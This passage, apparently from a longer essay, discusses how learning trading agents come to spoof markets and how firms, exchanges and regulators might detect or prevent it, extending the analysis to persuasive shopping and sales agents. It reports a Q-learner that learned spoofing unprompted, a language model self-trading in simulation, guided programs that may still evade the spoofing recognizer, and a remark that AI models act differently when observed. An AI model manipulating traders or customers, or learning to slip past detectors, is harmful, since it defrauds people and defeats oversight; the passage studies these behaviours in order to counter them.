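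The drawback of all these tests is that they need the program itself. A regulator that has only the orders can't rerun anything.

### The formal version

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for this kind of question. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the agent's decision, its score and relevant parts of the world, and arrows showing what influences what. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can improve its score by influencing that variable. Such an incentive can exist only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the score.

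One example is a system that chooses posts for a user and scores well when the user clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, but they can also do so by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to adapt to the user's interests without making the user more polarized and therefore more predictable.

Everitt and colleagues isolate the path through opinions with a nested counterfactual. They ask how often the user would click on an ordinary post if the user already held the opinions that a different post would have produced. The same calculation works for the spoof. If the program posts no bid and then offers its share, the plan is worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 ticks. If buyers nevertheless behaved as they would after a large bid, the same plan would be worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 ticks. The difference is 0.38 ticks, which equals the reaction profit.

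Before training, a firm can use a diagram to identify which variables its program might gain from controlling, but the diagram can't show whether the program will control them or whether anyone should object. A fund that splits a purchase into small pieces to avoid pushing up the price also improves its result through other traders' behavior, by keeping their reactions small.

### How far to trust a simulator

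A firm can't ask real traders to ignore its orders, so it has to run these tests in a simulator. It therefore matters whether Goldstein is right that learning programs, unlike people, won't behave differently just because they are in an experiment.

The argument works for a finished Q-learning table, which will choose the same action in the same state wherever it runs, but less well for the process that fills the table. Goldstein himself says that one can't analyze these programs in isolation, because they evolve with feedback from an environment made up of other algorithms. A program would gain nothing by spoofing traders who ignore the order book, but the same program might learn to spoof if it trained among traders who read it. The argument may not apply to language models at all, since Breeden has warned that AI models behave differently when someone is watching.

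Work by Nandi and colleagues suggests that much depends on the simulated traders. They fitted a formula for price reactions to Nasdaq data from June 21, 2012, and compared it with ABIDES, a simulator in which prices move only because of what more than 1,000 trading agents do. They then placed temporary orders near the best price in ABIDES. When these equaled the usual quantity at the best price, the mid-price moved by 0.09 half-spreads within a second, close to the 0.07 that the formula predicted for Microsoft. Orders six times as large also moved it by 0.09, while the formula predicted 0.24. If ABIDES, which is also a model, is accurate, a firm that relied on the formula would greatly overestimate what a large planted order could earn.

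A firm could reach opposite conclusions about the same program depending on which of two reasonable units it uses. Microsoft's price responded to the order book about 27 times as strongly as Apple's when measured in half-spreads, but less than twice as strongly when measured in ticks, because Apple's spread was many ticks wide.

A simulator test that finds manipulation deserves more weight than one that finds none. If a program finds a manipulative scheme in a plausible market, the firm knows that the program's reward and available actions allow it. If the program finds nothing, it may have needed more time or different traders. A careful firm would vary the traders, especially the share who read the order book, and repeat the tests as the program keeps learning.

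Such tests can find faults. When Nandi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 act as a market maker without any controls or warnings, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions because its new orders crossed its own earlier quotes. These trades create volume that involves nobody else, and traders who make them on purpose can face manipulation charges. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced the number to 2 of 30.

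Controls that checked each order before it reached the market reduced manipulation to zero, but also cut the model's trading volume by about 15%. The controls had to reject 16 attempts, so the zero doesn't measure what the model chose to do. Blocking orders can also hide attempts at spoofing. If a firm blocks orders that exceed twice the usual depth and its detector looks for orders of three times the usual depth, the detector will find nothing, whatever the program tries to do.

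### Teaching a program not to spoof

A firm can also try to change what the program learns. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) first trained a neural network to recognize spoofing. He put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated market with 500 traders who priced partly at random, 500 who traded toward their own estimate of the share's value, and ten fast traders who used the order book to predict prices. He cut the records into sequences of 20 actions and trained the network to tell the spoofer's sequences from everyone else's. Its only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. On about 520,000 new sequences, it made 36 false alarms and missed one spoof. It did far better than Lin and Yang's detector, probably because all the spoofing examples came from variants of one strategy.

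Byrd then replaced the spoofer with Q-learning programs. One could only buy at the current price, sell or wait, and it learned to make a modest profit. Another could also place bids slightly below the best price, cancel them and refresh them as the price moved. Its reward was trading profit minus a small cost per request, with no term for spoofing. After ten simulated days of training, it was spoofing the fast traders and earning more than 100 times as much as the first program. The available actions suited spoofing well, but the program learned on its own to combine them that way.

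To discourage this, Byrd used the recognizer's score, which runs from 0 to 1, in two ways. In reward shaping, the program receives

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − recognizer score)

when it closes a profitable position. A profit of $1,000 from a sequence that scores 0.8 counts as only $200.

In action reranking, the program checks each possible action before choosing one. It adds the action to its recent history, gets the recognizer's score for the result, and reduces the action's estimated value based on that score. Suppose a large bid has a value of 3 and selling has a value of 2. Under Byrd's rule, which turns values into probabilities, the program would choose the bid 73% of the time. If the bid would bring the score to 0.9 and selling would leave it at 0, the bid's value falls to 0.3 and the program chooses it only 15% of the time.

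The table shows average results per simulated day. The last column covers the nine fast traders other than the one closest to the exchange.

| Program | Recognizer score | Program's profit | Result for each fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that can't cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
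| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

Both methods cut the recognizer's score by at least 90% but left the program with about a third of its profit. They also eliminated the unrestricted learner's rare but enormous losses. Byrd thinks those losses happened when its planted bids traded by accident. He concludes that the guided programs were profitable without learning to spoof.

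The last column, however, suggests that the guided programs were still misleading the fast traders, who lost about 50 times as much to them as they did in markets with an honest program. Fast traders rely on the order book, and it is hard to see why else they would lose so much. The programs may have spoofed occasionally, or they may have found a form of spoofing that the recognizer didn't detect. Byrd equates spoofing with a high recognizer score for the purposes of the study, and he acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behavior it recognizes. Rerunning the guided programs against fast traders who ignored their orders would show how much of the remaining profit came from reactions to those orders.

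Manipulators and detectors adapt to each other, so a detector that works today will need updating. Byrd recommends using several detectors together. This should help, but a program trained against all of them may learn to evade them all, so a firm would be wise to keep at least one out of training and use it only for checking.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose a structure that would make this easier. They would place controls beside each program, at the firm, at the regulator and with independent auditors, who could hold a recognizer that the firm never sees. The firm-level controls could catch a spoof in which one program posts the bid and another sells, which a control on either program alone would miss. Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with spoofing but don't test it.

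A different approach changes the reward so that the program gains nothing from other traders' reactions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses causal influence diagrams to mark "delicate" parts of the world that an agent should have no incentive to control. A trading firm could treat other traders' behavior as delicate and reward its program only for the profit it would have made without their reactions. In the two-step example, the spoof would then earn 0.09 ticks and honest selling 0.352. This approach needs no recognizer that the program could learn to avoid. But the firm observes only actual profit, so it would have to estimate the profit without reactions, which brings back all the problems of simulation.

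### Changing the market instead

Exchanges can make planted orders less useful, whether a person or a program places them. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills all compatible ones at a single price. If the exchange keeps orders secret until the auction, a spoofer who cancels before it misleads nobody. A planted bid becomes visible only if it stays in the book through at least one auction, where it might trade.

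Batch auctions help against manipulation only if they keep information about orders secret until the orders are filled. Nasdaq's closing auction also fills orders at a single price, but Nasdaq announces the imbalance between buy and sell orders beforehand, and Athena's scheme relied on that announcement. Batch auctions also do little against momentum ignition, because the price in one auction can still attract trend followers to the next.

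How well a cancellation fee deters spoofing depends on whether the exchange charges it per order or per share. If every unfilled order in the two-step example counts as cancelled, the honest plan involves 1.41 cancelled orders on average after discounting and the spoof 1.28, so a flat fee per order would cost the honest seller slightly more. A fee per share works better. If the planted bid is for 15 shares, the spoofer cancels about 13.9 shares on average. A fee of a hundredth of a tick per share would reduce the value of the spoof to 0.331 ticks and the value of honest selling to 0.338.

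That tiny fee would take a large share of a market maker's earnings. The honest market maker from the previous section cancels 4,000 orders a day and trades 200. If each order and trade is for 100 shares, and the tick and spread are both one cent, it earns half a cent per share, or $100 a day. The fee would cost it $40 a day, which it would probably pass on to investors.

Nandi and colleagues found a similar pattern with direct limits. Blocking new orders from accounts that had cancelled more than 90% of their recent ones reduced an honest large market maker's volume by about 9%. Capping each account's waiting orders at twice the usual depth left most honest traders unharmed but removed only part of the gain from other traders' reactions. A cap at the usual depth shut the large market makers out almost entirely.

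The exchange could also hide part of the order book, as Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman proposed in 2018. Traders can't react to a planted order they can't see. Spoofing in Korea declined after the exchange there changed its disclosure rule, which suggests that this can work. But it would also hide honest orders, and in Wang and Wellman's simulations, many traders found those orders useful enough to keep reading the book even with a spoofer present.

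None of these changes would stop benchmark manipulation or over-pruning, since neither depends on planted orders.

### Agents that work through rankings, messages and offers

The success of many AI agents outside markets also depends on how people react to them. Examples include agents that rank products on a shopping site, write sales messages or negotiate prices. If such an agent learns to manipulate customers by trial and error, its owner's emails will be no more revealing than a trading firm's. When manipulation is rare, most alerts will again be false. A company that uses the detector described above to screen 10 million conversations, of which 100 are manipulative, will get about 100,000 false alerts. An agent trained to keep a recognizer's score low may also learn to do so without manipulating people any less.

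Counterfactual tests are in one respect easier on a website than on an exchange. A website can show a new ranking to a random half of its users and the old one to the rest, then compare how the two groups behave. This measures real people's reactions, so there is no need to simulate them. An exchange can't easily do this because its traders share one order book and one price.

The harder problem is deciding which reactions are legitimate. A large bid is suspicious if it is profitable only because of how others react. Applied to messages, the same test would flag even a doctor's honest advice, because every good argument works by changing someone's mind. For messages, it makes more sense to check whether the claims are true, such as by counting the stock when a sales agent writes that only two items are left, or whether people still accept the influence once they learn how it worked.

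Markets also keep unusually good records. An exchange has the time, price, size and owner of every order, including those that never traded. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* shows that these records are not always enough, even in markets where people bet on events, because investigators need communications and event logs from outside the market to find out whether someone influenced the event itself. When an agent persuades people over several weeks, one company may hold its messages while another company, or nobody, has a record of the decisions they led to. Collecting these records would also intrude on people's privacy far more than collecting orders does.

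Finally, market prices help investigators measure harm. If a planted order pushes the price down by a cent and it recovers a second later, they can estimate who lost money and how much. They have no such record of what a person would have believed without a conversation, and in Everitt and colleagues' example, the system records clicks but not opinions. Agents that give advice are furthest from the market case, while agents that make offers are closest, because investigators can compare each price with what other customers paid for the same thing.
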